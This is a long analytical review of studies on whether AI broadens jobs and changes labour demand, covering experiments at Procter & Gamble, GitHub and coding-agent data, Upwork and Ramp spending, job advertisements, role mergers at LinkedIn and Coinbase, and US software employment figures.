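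Candelon and Bojinov also advise companies to let mixed teams develop ideas with AI and then have people who know the field carry them out. This would bring back a hand-off, so the company would lose part of what it gains from broader jobs.

### One person with AI and two people without it

*The Cybernetic Teammate*, by a group led by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, Charles Ayoubi and Karim Lakhani, describes a much larger experiment at Procter & Gamble, which makes household products. In it, 791 professionals spent a day developing ideas for real problems in their own business units. The researchers randomly assigned each person to work alone or in a pair, and with or without AI. Every pair had one member from research and development and one from the commercial side. Independent evaluators then judged the proposals.

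Individuals with AI matched the quality of pairs without it. Without AI, researchers tended to suggest technical solutions and commercial staff tended to suggest commercial ones, but AI made both groups' proposals more balanced. For this kind of work, one person with AI could apparently supply much of what a colleague from another department used to contribute.

That is good evidence for the merging argument, because the company got similar proposals from half as many people. But most companies now have to choose between one person with AI and two people with AI, and one person with AI who does as well as two without it may still do worse than two with it. The experiment also ended at proposals, so nobody had to formulate the product, manufacture it or persuade a supermarket to stock it. A missing specialist would probably matter most at those stages.

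The results fit those from IG, where AI helped outsiders most with planning. Dell'Acqua and colleagues found that AI improved people's ideas but did little to help them choose between ideas. This gives some support to Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that deciding what to build remains human work, although the study used an early model. Participants used GPT-4, released in March 2023, according to the marketing trade publication Mi3. Individuals with GPT-4 already matched pairs working without AI, and newer models should make that result stronger. The finding that AI did little to help people choose between ideas is more likely to be out of date.

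Participants with AI also reported more positive emotions than those who worked alone without it. Some of Anthropic's engineers, who had used AI for much longer than a day, said they missed working with their colleagues. Staff may therefore enjoy working alone with AI at first but like it less once it becomes routine.

### Experienced developers and new kinds of code

None of these studies measured whether AI lets programmers work in unfamiliar areas of programming. Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (Science, 2026) tried to measure this using more than 30 million commits by about 160,000 developers on GitHub. They trained a program to recognise AI-written Python functions, using human-written code, mostly from 2018, before capable AI tools existed, and functions they had AI write to do the same things.

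By the end of 2024, AI was writing about 29 percent of new Python functions in the United States. Daniotti and colleagues compared each American developer's output across quarters, allowing for trends that affected everyone. An increase in AI use from zero to 29 percent was associated with a 3.6 percent rise in commits overall and a 6.2 percent rise among senior developers. Early-career developers had no statistically significant gain, even though newcomers to GitHub used AI for 37 percent of their code and the most experienced users for only 27 percent.

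To see whether developers were moving into new areas, the researchers looked at their use of libraries, packages of ready-made code for tasks such as drawing charts or querying databases. At the 29 percent rate of AI use, developers tried about 2.7 percent more new combinations of libraries, and senior developers again accounted for almost all the gain. Daniotti and colleagues suggest that experienced developers are quicker to understand AI's code and notice its mistakes. If that is right, the most skilled people are the best able to broaden their jobs, as optimists about senior engineers would expect.

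But adding a library shows only that a developer tried something new. The study did not measure code quality, and an increase of 2.7 percent is small. Errors in detecting AI-written code probably made all these estimates too low. The tools have also changed a lot since 2024. The later GitHub study by Demirer and colleagues found that supervised agents roughly doubled commits, so 3.6 percent is no longer a useful estimate of the gain. The difference between senior and junior developers may have lasted longer, because it depends on people's ability to judge code as well as on the AI's ability to write it.

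### Code that nobody else wrote

A designer who can't program has to let AI write all the code. Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-chat*, provide the best recent evidence on what happens then. They run the collection of volunteers' coding sessions that Narayanan and Kapoor cited, which by September 2026 held almost 18,000 sessions from more than 700 projects. They count a session as vibe coding if the agent wrote at least 99 percent of the code that the developer finally saved, so an engineer who read every line but changed nothing would count as a vibe coder.

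| Who wrote the saved code | Share of sessions | Agent's code that survived | New vulnerabilities per 1,000 lines | Median AI cost per 100 lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | 25% | Not applicable | 0.12 | $1.33 |
| Developer and agent | 34% | 56% | 0.15 | $0.92 |
| The agent (vibe coding) | 41% | 65% | 0.47 | $2.71 |

Vibe-coded changes introduced almost four times as many security vulnerabilities per line as code that people wrote themselves. At these rates, a 10,000-line program would contain about five new vulnerabilities if an agent wrote it and about one if a developer did. When developers and agents wrote code together, the rate was only slightly higher than for developers alone. Agents can evidently contribute to code that is about as safe as human code, at least when someone who understands the code also works on it, but designers and marketers often lack that understanding.

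These developers also interrupted the agent or objected to its work on half of their prompts, while the agent stopped to ask for clarification on only about 3 percent. An agent that rarely asks questions suits people who know what they want and can tell when they haven't got it. Beginners would benefit more from one that asked more questions, because they don't know which details they have left out.

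The comparison is an imperfect guide to how outsiders would do. Most of the people studied are programmers, so someone with no training might do worse. The people studied may also choose vibe coding for experiments where security matters less, which would make the agent's code look more dangerous than it is in serious projects. Discarded code isn't necessarily a sign of failure, since a developer may ask for three versions and keep one.

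The figures have already improved. The share of agents' code that was kept rose from 44 percent, as cited by Narayanan and Kapoor in June, to 59 percent in September, and the relative vulnerability rate fell from 9 times to 3.8 times. Better models probably explain some of the change, but Baumann and colleagues have also added many new sessions, and the newer developers may work differently. Vibe coding rose from under 20 percent of sessions in February to more than half in recent months, so the total number of vulnerabilities could grow even while the rate per line falls.

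### When lawyers and managers use coding agents

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) looks at people outside software more directly. It covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by about 235,000 people from October 2025 to April 2026. Claude read each transcript and inferred the user's occupation from clues such as file names and vocabulary. A lawyer who wrote a script to find missing clauses in contracts counted as a lawyer, even though the work was programming.

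The researchers counted a session as a verified success if Claude judged that the user had reached their goal and there was firm evidence, such as a passing test or the user's explicit confirmation. Among sessions that produced code, 34 percent of those by people in software-related jobs were verified successes, compared with 29 percent of those by everyone else. Including partial successes raises the rates to 89 and 88 percent. Each of the ten largest occupational groups came within seven percentage points of the software group, and managers did slightly better.

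Knowing the subject made more difference. Claude rated how well each user seemed to understand the task. Novices had verified success in 15 percent of sessions, compared with 28 to 33 percent for people rated intermediate or higher. When something went wrong, novices gave up without any code in 19 percent of cases, against 5 to 7 percent for everyone else. These comparisons adjust for differences in the type and estimated value of the work. Expertise beyond the intermediate level added little.

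This resembles the result at IG, where the marketers knew enough about marketing in general to write good articles with AI. It also suggests that workers can broaden their jobs without mastering the new field, which fits Hosseini and Lichtinger's estimates of lower entry barriers.

However, Anthropic counts an accountant who has never written Python as having "expertise" if they know exactly which rules a script must apply to the accounts. The accountant is still solving an accounting problem. Such cases are good evidence that people can build tools for their own work, but weaker evidence that the accountant could take over an engineer's job of building and maintaining programs for other people.

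The comparison between occupations may also overstate how well people outside software do. Lawyers and managers may ask for simpler programs than engineers do, and the data leave out people who found Claude Code too difficult to start using. Code that passes tests can still have the kind of vulnerability that Baumann and colleagues found. Anthropic would sell more subscriptions if people outside software believed they could program, and it used its own model to judge whether sessions with that model had succeeded. It reports that its classifiers agreed with a stronger model on most sessions, but it did not check whether anyone used the code after the session.

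The technologists at IG could not write marketing articles as well as specialists, yet Anthropic's managers and lawyers seemed to program almost as well as software workers. One likely reason is that the Anthropic workers had newer models. Another is that users can run a program to see whether it works, but a developer who doesn't know marketing has no similar test for an article. If the second reason matters, outsiders will find it easier to move into programming than into marketing, however good the models become. But people in other fields already ask ChatGPT for marketing work slightly more often than for engineering work, so they may be attempting more of the work they are less able to judge.

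### Which findings better models have overtaken

Candelon and Bojinov expect the wall they found to move as AI improves, and it probably has, since IG's tools date from 2024. By 2026, according to research that Baumann and colleagues cite, coding agents could complete about half of the programming tasks that take a person twelve hours. Current models also write much better first drafts. The technologists' score of about 3.4 is therefore probably too low for someone using AI today, as is the small share of work that Anthropic's engineers felt able to delegate in August 2025.

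Better models have not yet removed the advantage of knowing the field. Over the seven months of Anthropic's session data, success rates rose for both software workers and everyone else, but the gap between them stayed at five points. That gap is already small, and seven months is a short period. The gap could also persist because people attempt harder tasks as the tools improve, which would hide some of the outsiders' progress.

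AI could also improve so much that users no longer need to edit its drafts or check its code. A developer could then produce a marketing article as good as a web analyst's by using the AI's draft unedited, but the company would no longer need the developer's help. Vendraminelli told Harvard Business Review that when AI can't do a job alone, it narrows the gap between workers only in some situations. Broader jobs therefore depend on AI being able to help people work outside their field while still being unable to do that work alone.

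## Whether employers want broader jobs and buy more labour for them

Even if AI lets people do work outside their own field, employers may not want to hire them for it. A company can let its marketers write code and still post job ads only for marketers. Job postings, contracts and spending records are therefore better evidence of employers' demand than ChatGPT messages in which people work on tasks from other fields.

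The Upwork study by Chin and colleagues provides the most direct evidence of what employers ask for. It compares AI-related postings with other postings on the site. A posting is AI-related if the client asks for AI skills, requires AI tools or wants someone to improve AI output. A language model classified the postings using their full text.

### Familiar projects with some AI work added

AI-related postings are only slightly broader than other postings when measured by the number of distinct tasks, with an average of 3.35 compared with 3.19, a difference of 5 percent. Clients who mention AI are more likely to ask for three or four tasks and less likely to ask for one or two, but no more likely to ask for five or more.

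The combinations of tasks differ more. Chin and colleagues called a pair of tasks uncommon if it appeared in fewer than 200 postings from before generative AI. On average, 8.4 percent of the pairs in AI-related postings were uncommon, compared with 2.4 percent in other postings. A project with four tasks has six pairs, so there would be about one uncommon pair for every two AI-related projects of that size, and one for every seven others.

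But most of the unusual task pairs in AI-related postings include AI work. In 98.6 percent of these pairs, each task had already appeared in at least 200 of the older postings, but clients had rarely asked for the two together. The table covers only AI-related postings.

| Tasks in the pair | Share of all pairs | How many of these pairs were uncommon |
|---|---|---|
| Two traditional tasks | 60% | 3.4% |
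| One AI task and one traditional task | 33% | 12.1% |
| Two AI tasks | 7% | 15.7% |

In postings that involve AI, pairs of traditional tasks are only slightly more likely to be uncommon than pairs in postings that don't. Under a second definition of an AI task, 2.2 percent of these pairs are uncommon, slightly less than in postings without AI. The comparison is rough because the table gives more weight to postings with many tasks, but it suggests that clients mostly add AI work to familiar projects, such as adding AI-generated video to an editing job. There is much less evidence that they ask one freelancer to cover two older specialisms, as a full-stack engineer or full-cycle recruiter does. Chin and colleagues warn against concluding that AI has broadly caused traditional tasks to be recombined.

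They also compared postings with the same number of tasks, in the same category of work and the same month. In AI-related postings with two or three tasks, the pairs of tasks had been about 40 percent less common before generative AI than those in the comparison postings. For creative work with generative AI, they had been about 60 percent less common. This measure leaves out pairs found in fewer than 20 of the older postings, so completely new combinations don't explain the result. But the compared postings can contain different tasks, so part of the difference may come from which tasks clients chose rather than how they combined them.

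AI-related work has also spread to more activities. In early 2023 it was as concentrated as work split equally among 14.6 kinds of task, and by late 2025 that number had risen to 21.2. But this measures variety across all the postings together, so it could rise because clients sought specialists in more fields, even if no individual job had broadened.

### More hours at almost the same rate

Chin and colleagues found that clients offered budgets about 52 percent larger for fixed-price projects when the work was AI-related, after controlling for the category of work and the month. Hourly rates for AI-related work were only 1.5 percent higher, but freelancers hired by the hour for it recorded 41 percent more hours in their first 90 days.

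This gives some support to the expectation that AI will increase the amount of work employers buy. Chin and colleagues suggest that when individual steps cost less, clients try more alternatives, spend longer refining the result or give one person a larger project. The figures give less support to Andrew Ng's prediction of higher pay. If the fixed-price projects also took 41 percent more hours, their larger budgets would raise hourly pay by only about 8 percent.

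Breadth alone is unlikely to explain the extra work, since a project with 5 percent more tasks wouldn't normally need 41 percent more hours. AI-related projects may be different kinds of work. For example, one client might want a broken contact form repaired while another wants a chatbot that can look up customers' orders, and both might post under web development in the same month. The chatbot involves AI, takes longer and costs more, but that doesn't mean the first client would buy more hours if the repair job were broader. Clients who commission AI projects may also have more money.

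Chin and colleagues call their comparisons descriptive and do not claim that AI caused the differences. They compare AI-related work with other work, but a test of job broadening would compare broad projects with narrow ones. Ideally, the test would follow the same clients over time and include the projects they stopped posting.

Those missing projects matter because the hours figure is per contract. A client who used to hire three freelancers for 20 hours each might now hire one for 28 hours. The average contract would be 40 percent longer, but the client would be buying 28 hours in total instead of 60. The figure also leaves out postings that never led to a hire.

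### Work that clients no longer buy

Many clients may now use ChatGPT to write blog posts and product descriptions themselves instead of commissioning them. Content writing accounts for 14.5 percent of the ChatGPT conversations Chin and colleagues sampled, but only 1.3 percent of Upwork postings in the first half of 2026. From early 2023 to early 2025, content-writing postings fell at more than twice the rate of postings overall.

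That comparison also shows that total postings fell. Video and animation postings grew by about a third relative to the rest of the marketplace, so their number rose only if total postings fell by less than a quarter.

If ChatGPT were substituting for freelancers, categories of work that were relatively common in ChatGPT use should have lost share on Upwork, and relatively uncommon ones should have gained it. This was true of 43 of 63 categories. Another 14 lost share despite light use of ChatGPT, and six gained share despite heavy use. Substitution therefore seems to explain part of the change, but clients' needs and other software must matter too.

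Spending records show some companies buying much less freelance work. Stevens (2026), in *Payrolls to Prompts*, used data from his employer, Ramp, which sells expense-management software. He followed companies that had paid for freelancers through Upwork, Fiverr or similar marketplaces in each of the first two quarters of 2022. From late 2021 to the third quarter of 2025, the marketplaces' share of these companies' total spending fell from 0.66 to 0.14 percent, while the share going to OpenAI and Anthropic rose from zero to 2.85 percent. By the second quarter of 2025, more than half of the companies were spending nothing on the marketplaces.

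Some of these companies would have stopped buying freelance work anyway. Stevens selected companies that were buying it in early 2022, and a company that hires a designer for a new website may not need one three years later. AI's share of total spending also rose by more than five times as much as the freelance share fell, so most of the increase can't have simply replaced spending on these freelancers.

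To isolate substitution, Stevens compared companies by how much they depended on freelancers in 2022. Among companies that had devoted at least three-quarters of their spending to freelance marketplaces, that share fell by 15 percentage points relative to the least dependent companies. Their share of spending on AI rose by 0.8 points. Stevens concludes that these companies spent three cents more on AI for every dollar they cut from freelance work, but his two main estimates imply about five cents, which better matches the 20- to 25-fold saving he reports. For companies that had devoted between half and three-quarters of their spending to freelancers, he estimates an extra 30 cents on AI per dollar cut.

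Even if the estimate in cents is right, it leaves out part of the cost of replacing a freelancer. An employee has to prompt the AI and check its work, and Stevens cannot observe the cost of that time or of any engineers the company hires to run its AI systems. If a manager spends ten hours on work that used to take a freelancer twenty, the company has bought less labour and also broadened the manager's job.

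The companies that depended most on freelancers may also have been at an unusual peak in early 2022. A start-up that spends 80 percent of its money on contractors in one quarter will probably spend a smaller share later, with or without AI. Stevens acknowledges that this group's marketplace spending was significantly higher in late 2021, so some of the decline may have begun before ChatGPT. He argues that the later drop was much larger and lasted. The timing and size of that drop make some substitution likely, but the estimate of three cents on the dollar is too uncertain to use in a forecast.

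Stevens does not conclude that total demand for labour fell. Companies that cut freelance spending might have hired permanent staff, or other workers to build and maintain AI systems. His results are also consistent with larger AI-related contracts on Upwork, since some companies can stop buying many small jobs while others commission a few big ones.

### Rewriting the job advertisement

Wang, Wei and Wang (2026), in *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand*, examined 9.37 million American job advertisements from January 2021 to June 2025, sampled from more than 188 million. They used one language model to extract three to ten tasks from each advertisement and another to judge whether AI could halve the time each task took without reducing quality. They gave half weight to tasks that needed extra software around the AI and double weight to specialised tasks.

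Average exposure on this scale fell from 0.404 before ChatGPT to 0.389 afterwards. Employers may have advertised fewer of the most exposed jobs, or changed the tasks within similar jobs. Wang and colleagues compared advertisements for the same occupation, industry and level of seniority to distinguish between these explanations.

An invented example shows how the calculation works. Suppose there are only two kinds of job:

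| Job | Share of advertisements, before | Share, after | Exposure, before | Exposure, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copywriter | 50% | 40% | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Nurse | 50% | 60% | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Average exposure falls from 0.50 to 0.40. It would have fallen by 0.06 if only the shares had changed, and by 0.05 if only the copywriter's tasks had changed. These add up to 0.11. The extra 0.01 is the interaction between the two changes, which arises because the redesign affects fewer advertisements once copywriters have lost share.

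From the third quarter of 2023, changes in which jobs employers advertised accounted for 52 percent of the movement in exposure, redesign for 39.5 percent and the interaction for 8.5 percent. These percentages are calculated by adding up the sizes of the effects regardless of direction, so they are not exactly shares of the fall in exposure. In the example, they would be 50, 42 and 8 percent.

Redesign therefore seems to be an important part of how employers are adjusting, but it need not broaden jobs. A job with four equally important tasks, two of which AI can speed up, has an exposure of 0.5. Dropping one of those two tasks narrows the job and lowers its exposure to 0.33. Adding client meetings instead, which AI cannot speed up, broadens the job but also lowers its exposure, to 0.4. Wang and colleagues would count both changes as redesign.

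The exposure measure can also miss broadening. If AI can speed up all of a back-end engineer's tasks and the employer adds interface design, which AI can also speed up, exposure stays at 1. To find broader jobs in these data, researchers would have to count tasks or identify those that came from other occupations. An advertisement can also change because a recruiter describes the same work differently.

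The overall fall of 0.015 was small, equivalent to replacing one exposed task with an unexposed one in about one of every seven advertisements, if each lists ten equally important tasks. Redesign accounted for 24 percent of the movement among advertisements labelled senior and 18 percent among those labelled junior. It accounted for 45 percent among those with no clear label, which made up 87 percent of the sample and therefore largely determine the figures for the job market as a whole.

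AI may not have caused all of these changes. Jobs highly exposed to AI are common in finance, information and professional services, which are also sensitive to interest rates. When Wang and colleagues repeated the calculation within industries, redesign remained about as large, but shifts in hiring became smaller. Employers also began moving away from the more exposed senior jobs in the second quarter of 2022, several months before ChatGPT's release. The evidence on redesign is therefore stronger than the evidence that AI moved hiring from one occupation to another, and neither shows whether employers wanted more workers overall.

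### Broader work with fewer human abilities

Cantarella, Molinari and Strozzi (2026), in *Becoming The Man Without Qualities?*, used O*NET data from 2011 to 2025 to look for changes in what jobs require of workers. For each occupation, they combined ratings of the importance of about 120 abilities, skills and areas of knowledge with the level of proficiency required in each. They made two estimates of each occupation's exposure to AI, one from AI models' benchmark scores and one from the amount of AI research and news related to each capability.

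Within an occupation, the required proficiency tended to rise for capabilities that were more exposed to AI. But total requirements fell more, or rose less, in occupations with more exposure overall. If an occupation was 0.25 points higher on the zero-to-one exposure scale, the change in its total requirements was about 3.5 percentage points lower when exposure was measured with benchmark scores, and 6.5 points lower when it was measured with research and news. Cantarella and colleagues conclude that jobs are becoming more specialised, with higher demands on a narrower range of capabilities, which they describe as a form of deskilling.

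That is compatible with AI broadening jobs, because "breadth" here means the combined level of the requirements. An occupation that still needed all its old capabilities, but each at a slightly lower level, would count as narrower. A worker can also take on more tasks while needing fewer capabilities, because AI supplies some of those capabilities. For example, a recruiter who uses AI to schedule interviews and write contracts has a broader range of tasks, but may need less skill at organising and writing.

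When Cantarella and colleagues tested abilities, skills and knowledge separately, the decline was statistically significant only for abilities, which include physical ones such as strength and stamina. Their measure based on research and news ranks stamina as the capability most exposed to AI, probably because of work on robots. The measure is therefore a poor guide to how language models are affecting office jobs.

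Much of the change also happened before those models existed. The benchmark scores cover 2023 to 2025, but the change in job requirements starts in 2011, and some occupations' latest O*NET ratings are several years old. The results may therefore reflect earlier software or long-running changes in these occupations. They support distinguishing the range of tasks in a job from the range of human skills it needs, but they are weak evidence that generative AI has narrowed either one.

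### When workers can move to their other tasks

Employers may keep someone whose work AI partly automates if the person has other useful things to do. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market* (2025), Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues tested this with résumés and job postings from 2010 to 2023. They identified employees who built AI applications at each company, learned from their résumés what the applications did, and matched the applications to tasks in the company's other jobs.

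Their model distinguishes a job's average exposure from how concentrated that exposure is. Suppose an office worker has five equally long tasks. A program that takes over one of them, such as expense reports, lets the worker spend the time saved on the other four. A program that does a fifth of each task creates the same average exposure but leaves the worker no unaffected task to move to. Hampole and colleagues therefore expected employers to keep more workers when exposure was concentrated.

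Companies that adopt AI may differ in other ways from those that don't, so simply comparing the two could mislead. To address this, Hampole and colleagues looked at which universities each company had historically recruited from. If those universities later produced more graduates who went into AI, the company could adopt AI more cheaply, for reasons largely unrelated to its need for workers such as accountants.

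One study found that a one-standard-deviation rise in an occupation's average exposure to AI reduced its share of a company's employment by about 14.5 percent over five years. A similar rise in the concentration of that exposure increased the share by about 7.5 percent. If both rose together, workers' ability to shift their effort would offset only about half of the loss.

Company growth offset more of the loss in labour demand. Companies that adopted AI gained revenue and employees, and they employed many people in exposed occupations. Within companies, employment in highly exposed occupations fell by an estimated 3.1 percent relative to the least exposed ones. When Hampole and colleagues included company growth, the highly paid jobs that were most exposed slightly increased their share of total employment. Business, financial and engineering occupations still lost nearly 2 percent of their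 employment share over five years. Adopters may also have grown partly by taking customers from rivals, in which case some of the new jobs replaced jobs elsewhere.

This is the best evidence here that flexible jobs protect workers, but it concerns people moving between tasks they already had. It does not show that employers hire more people when they add tasks from another occupation. By the same reasoning, a broader job should give a worker more tasks to spend the time AI saves on, as long as AI can't do the new tasks too.

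Generative AI may make that condition harder to meet. Most of the systems in the study were older and built for particular purposes, whereas a single current model can write code, draft advertisements and screen candidates. If AI mainly speeds up coding, an engineer can spend the time saved on reviewing and planning, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect. As AI takes on those tasks too, exposure becomes less concentrated and the engineer has fewer other tasks to move to.

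### Companies that merged the roles

LinkedIn has gone further than most companies by making the broader role official. According to Lenny's Newsletter's *Why LinkedIn is turning PMs into AI-powered "full stack builders"*, the company introduced a "Full Stack Builder" title with its own career ladder. It also replaced its training programme for junior product managers with one that teaches coding, design and product management together. LinkedIn's advertisement for the two-year programme, *Associate Product Builder (APB)*, describes the job as a blend of product manager, designer and engineer. Applicants submit a working product instead of a résumé, according to Supra Insider.

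These changes are good evidence that LinkedIn wants broader workers. A career ladder is a bigger commitment than a line in a job advertisement, because managers have to use it to decide whom to promote and what to pay them. But the new title doesn't show whether LinkedIn will hire as many builders as it used to hire junior product managers, or use them to replace some junior designers and engineers as well.

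In May 2026, LinkedIn announced job cuts, including in engineering, product and marketing. Engadget's *LinkedIn is reportedly laying off five percent of its workforce* puts the number at about 875 of more than 17,500 full-time staff, and cites a source who told Reuters that the company was not explicitly blaming AI. Chief executive Daniel Shapero told employees that LinkedIn needed to operate more profitably, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft's LinkedIn Is Cutting Jobs in Latest Industry Cull* (2026).

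LinkedIn therefore had fewer jobs after it began merging roles, but this doesn't show that merging them caused the cuts. The cuts also affected the Global Business Organization, and the company was reducing spending on events and unused offices. A better test would compare how many product managers, designers and engineers LinkedIn employed before merging the roles with how many people did their combined work a year later, and would check whether similar companies that kept the roles separate saw the same change.

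In May 2025, Semafor reported that Microsoft, which owns LinkedIn, planned to increase its number of software engineers while caring less about their technical abilities. That is close to what optimists predict for broader jobs. But it was only a plan, and Bloomberg's report on LinkedIn describes Microsoft as steadily cutting jobs in recent years while spending heavily on data centres. Microsoft could still employ more engineers by cutting other jobs.

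Coinbase, which runs a cryptocurrency exchange, announced broader jobs and layoffs together. Fortune (2026) reported in May that the company was cutting 14 percent of its staff, just under 700 people, and getting rid of "pure managers", who did no other work. In a memo reproduced by Swipefile, Coinbase said that layers of management created a "coordination tax". It also said it would experiment with one-person teams, in which the same person would work as engineer, designer and product manager.

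The memo argues, almost exactly as despecialisation theory does, that merging jobs means less coordination and fewer people. But Coinbase announced the cuts before its experiment could show whether one-person teams worked. It also gave the downturn in cryptocurrency markets as a reason. Dan Dolev, an analyst at the bank Mizuho, thought this was "probably the real reason for most of the cuts", according to SmarterX. Coinbase clearly wanted both broader jobs and fewer workers, but its cuts are not clear evidence that broader jobs had reduced the number of workers it needed.

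Some employers have merged roles without deciding how the new job should work. *How to manage the inevitable mess of running a company* (Gothelf, 2026) describes two companies, with about 100 and about 4,000 employees, that were combining the designer and product manager roles into "creators" or "builders". Each person in the merged role was supposed to take an idea all the way to a finished product, but nobody had worked out how to make this run smoothly. Gothelf heard this from two relatives who work at the companies, so it is weak evidence of how common the problem is.

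He also quotes Andrew Ambrosino of OpenAI, who calls getting rid of the product role "a terrible idea". Ambrosino says that, similarly, being able to use Excel doesn't qualify someone to work on the finance team. This is a fair objection to giving everyone the same job, but it is weaker against merging neighbouring roles, since many designers already know a good deal about products. An employer could let a designer handle small features alone and keep a product manager to decide which features are worth building.

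## Software engineering: total jobs, junior hiring and pay

LinkedIn and Coinbase had several reasons to cut jobs, so their layoffs are weak evidence on whether employers in general need fewer engineers. National figures also cover companies that make no announcements. In the United States, the number of software developers has kept growing since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, but little of that growth has been among beginners.

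### More software and more developers

Bessen puts the number of US software developers at 2.5 million in February 2026, a record and over 400,000 more than when ChatGPT appeared. He attributes this to demand for software growing faster than productivity. Output per developer rose 3.9 percent a year from 2003 to 2022 and 6.0 percent a year from 2022 to 2025, while total software output, adjusted for price changes, grew about 9.3 percent a year.

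These figures are inconsistent if they all describe the years since 2022. If output grew 9.3 percent a year and productivity grew 6.0 percent, the number of developers grew 3.1 percent a year, which would have added only about 220,000 by February 2026. An increase from 2.1 million to 2.5 million in 39 months requires growth of about 5.5 percent a year.

Bessen does not state the period for the 9.3 percent, but it makes more sense as an average since 2003. He says output per developer rose by 150 percent between 2003 and 2025, or about 4.3 percent a year.

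| How the figures are combined | Output growth a year | Productivity growth a year | Job growth a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.3 percent as the rate since 2022 | 9.3% | 6.0% | 3.1% |
| 9.3 percent as the average since 2003 | 9.3% | 4.3% | 4.8% |
| Output growth that the recent headcounts require | 11.8% | 6.0% | 5.5% |

If 9.3 percent is the long-run average, output growth must have risen to almost 12 percent a year since 2022. Some of the mismatch may also arise because the headcounts compare single months, while the productivity figures cover whole years.

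Bessen's growth rates also don't show whether cheaper software caused the rise in the number of developers. He calculates productivity by dividing output by the number of developers, so output grows faster than productivity whenever that number grows, whatever the reason. The rise itself is still good evidence against the forecasts of mass layoffs that Bessen was answering.

It is weaker evidence about what will happen as AI improves, because national productivity had not yet risen much. Output per developer in 2025 would have been only about 6 percent lower if it had kept growing at its old rate of 3.9 percent. The case studies Bessen cites found gains from AI of 30 percent, 50 percent or more. Employment has therefore held up through only a small part of the productivity increase those studies suggest.

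Bessen thinks the rest will be manageable too, because developers' output more than doubled after 2003 while their numbers grew. But at the average pace over that period, a 50 percent gain took about ten years. If AI produces the same gain in two or three, companies will have much less time to think of new software to buy.

### Coders compared with their industries

Federal Reserve Board economists Crane and Soto (2026), in *AI and Coder Employment*, examined whether employment in all programming-heavy occupations changed course after ChatGPT's release. Before the release, employment of these "coders" grew by about 4.9 percent a year, compared with 1.3 percent for private employment as a whole. Coder employment has since grown by about 1 percent a year.

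Some of this slowdown could come from the industries where coders work. If software companies shrink because borrowing has become expensive, they may lay off engineers and receptionists alike, even if AI plays no role. Crane and Soto therefore calculated how many coders there would be if they had remained the same share of each industry's workforce as it grew or shrank.

Suppose, for example, that half of an economy's coders work for software companies and half for banks. If the rest of the staff grows by 4 percent at the software companies and not at all at the banks, coder employment should grow by 2 percent. If coder employment instead falls by 1 percent, the 3-percentage-point difference is specific to coders. Crane and Soto made this comparison for each month across many industries and measured how far the difference widened after November 2022.

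| Industries | Coder job growth a year before ChatGPT | Since ChatGPT | Extra slowdown after the industry control |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 4.9% | 1.0% | 3.2 points |
| More than 10 percent of staff are coders | 6.1% | −0.1% | 3.6 points |
| All others | 3.9% | 1.9% | 3.0 points |

The control tends to predict too much growth. Before ChatGPT existed, employment was falling behind the prediction by almost 4 percent a year even in the jobs least exposed to AI. Crane and Soto therefore rely on the change after November 2022. In the main version of the test, that change was about 3 points for coders and close to zero for the least exposed jobs.

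Payroll figures in the same paper suggest that the slowdown specific to coders may be smaller than Crane and Soto's estimate of 3 points. In industries that employ many coders, total employment grew by roughly 4 percent a year before ChatGPT's release and has since fallen by about 1 percent a year. Coder employment grew about 2 points a year faster than total employment in those industries before the release and about 1 point faster since, so its relative growth slowed by only about 1 point. This calculation combines two surveys that group industries slightly differently, and Crane and Soto consider their estimate conservative, but the result is still a reason to be cautious about the 3-point figure.

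The timing is also unclear. The gap between coders and the prediction widened mainly from the middle of 2024, when AI could do much more than in 2022 and employers had had time to react. But Crane and Soto's statistical test for sudden changes in the trend found one in June 2022, five months before ChatGPT came out. They suspect the test picked up the end of the pandemic rather than the arrival of AI.

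Over three years, a shortfall of 3 percent a year adds up to about 500,000 coding jobs. Crane and Soto warn against concluding that AI eliminated that many jobs from the economy, because most of the people who would have filled them found other work. They add that AI may be changing the work in other occupations, so that someone who would have become a coder now takes a management job that uses coding skills. In that case, some of the missing coders have the kind of broad job Andrew Ng recommends but count as managers.

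### How both counts can be right

Bessen compares employment with its level in 2022, while Crane and Soto compare it with the level it would have reached on its earlier trend. A group of 100 coders that kept growing by 4.9 percent a year would have reached about 117 by February 2026. At 1 percent a year, it would have reached 103, which is higher than where it started but 12 percent below the trend.

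Whether coder employment shows a shortfall also depends on the trend used for comparison. Employment is still fairly close to the straight-line trend from 2016 to 2019, so a comparison that ignores the pandemic boom might show little sign of a shortfall.

The two studies also cover different groups of workers. Crane and Soto's coders include web developers, database administrators, physicists and people who program machine tools, as well as software developers. There were about 5.7 million of these coders in late 2022. About 37 percent of them, or a little over 2 million, were software developers, which is close to Bessen's starting figure. If the counts are comparable, the number of software developers has since risen by 400,000 while the number of other coders has fallen by about 200,000.

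Part of the growth in the number of developers may come from programmers whose jobs have broadened, which would not increase the number of people who write software. As Narayanan and Kapoor pointed out, a programmer who starts designing software can move into the developer category without changing jobs. Bessen notes that the job title "computer programmer" has been declining for decades.

Self-employment probably explains less of the difference. Narayanan and Kapoor objected that Federal Reserve research could not capture it, but Crane and Soto take coders' share of employment from the Current Population Survey, a household survey that includes the self-employed. An engineer who becomes a freelance developer should therefore still count towards that share, though one who founds a company and describes themselves as its chief executive would not. Crane and Soto then multiply the share by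 a payroll total that excludes the self-employed. Bessen does not say whether his count includes them, so they could account for some of the difference.

The Federal Reserve figures support another of Narayanan and Kapoor's claims, that much of the growth in software work will happen outside the software industry. Coder employment has stopped growing in the industries that employ the most coders, but it is still rising by almost 2 percent a year in other industries.

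The largest employers of coders are firms that design computer systems for clients. Their total employment grew by more than 3 percent a year before the pandemic and has shrunk by more than 1 percent a year since ChatGPT's release. These firms would probably lose jobs early if clients began building software for themselves, but they would also lose jobs if clients were just ending projects started during the pandemic.

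### A rebound in job advertisements

Software job postings began to recover in 2025. Indeed Hiring Lab, the research arm of the job site Indeed, reported in July 2026 that US software postings had risen almost 15 percent since late February 2025, while postings for all jobs had fallen 7 percent. But software postings were still 27.5 percent below their level just before the pandemic, whereas postings overall were back to about their pre-pandemic level.

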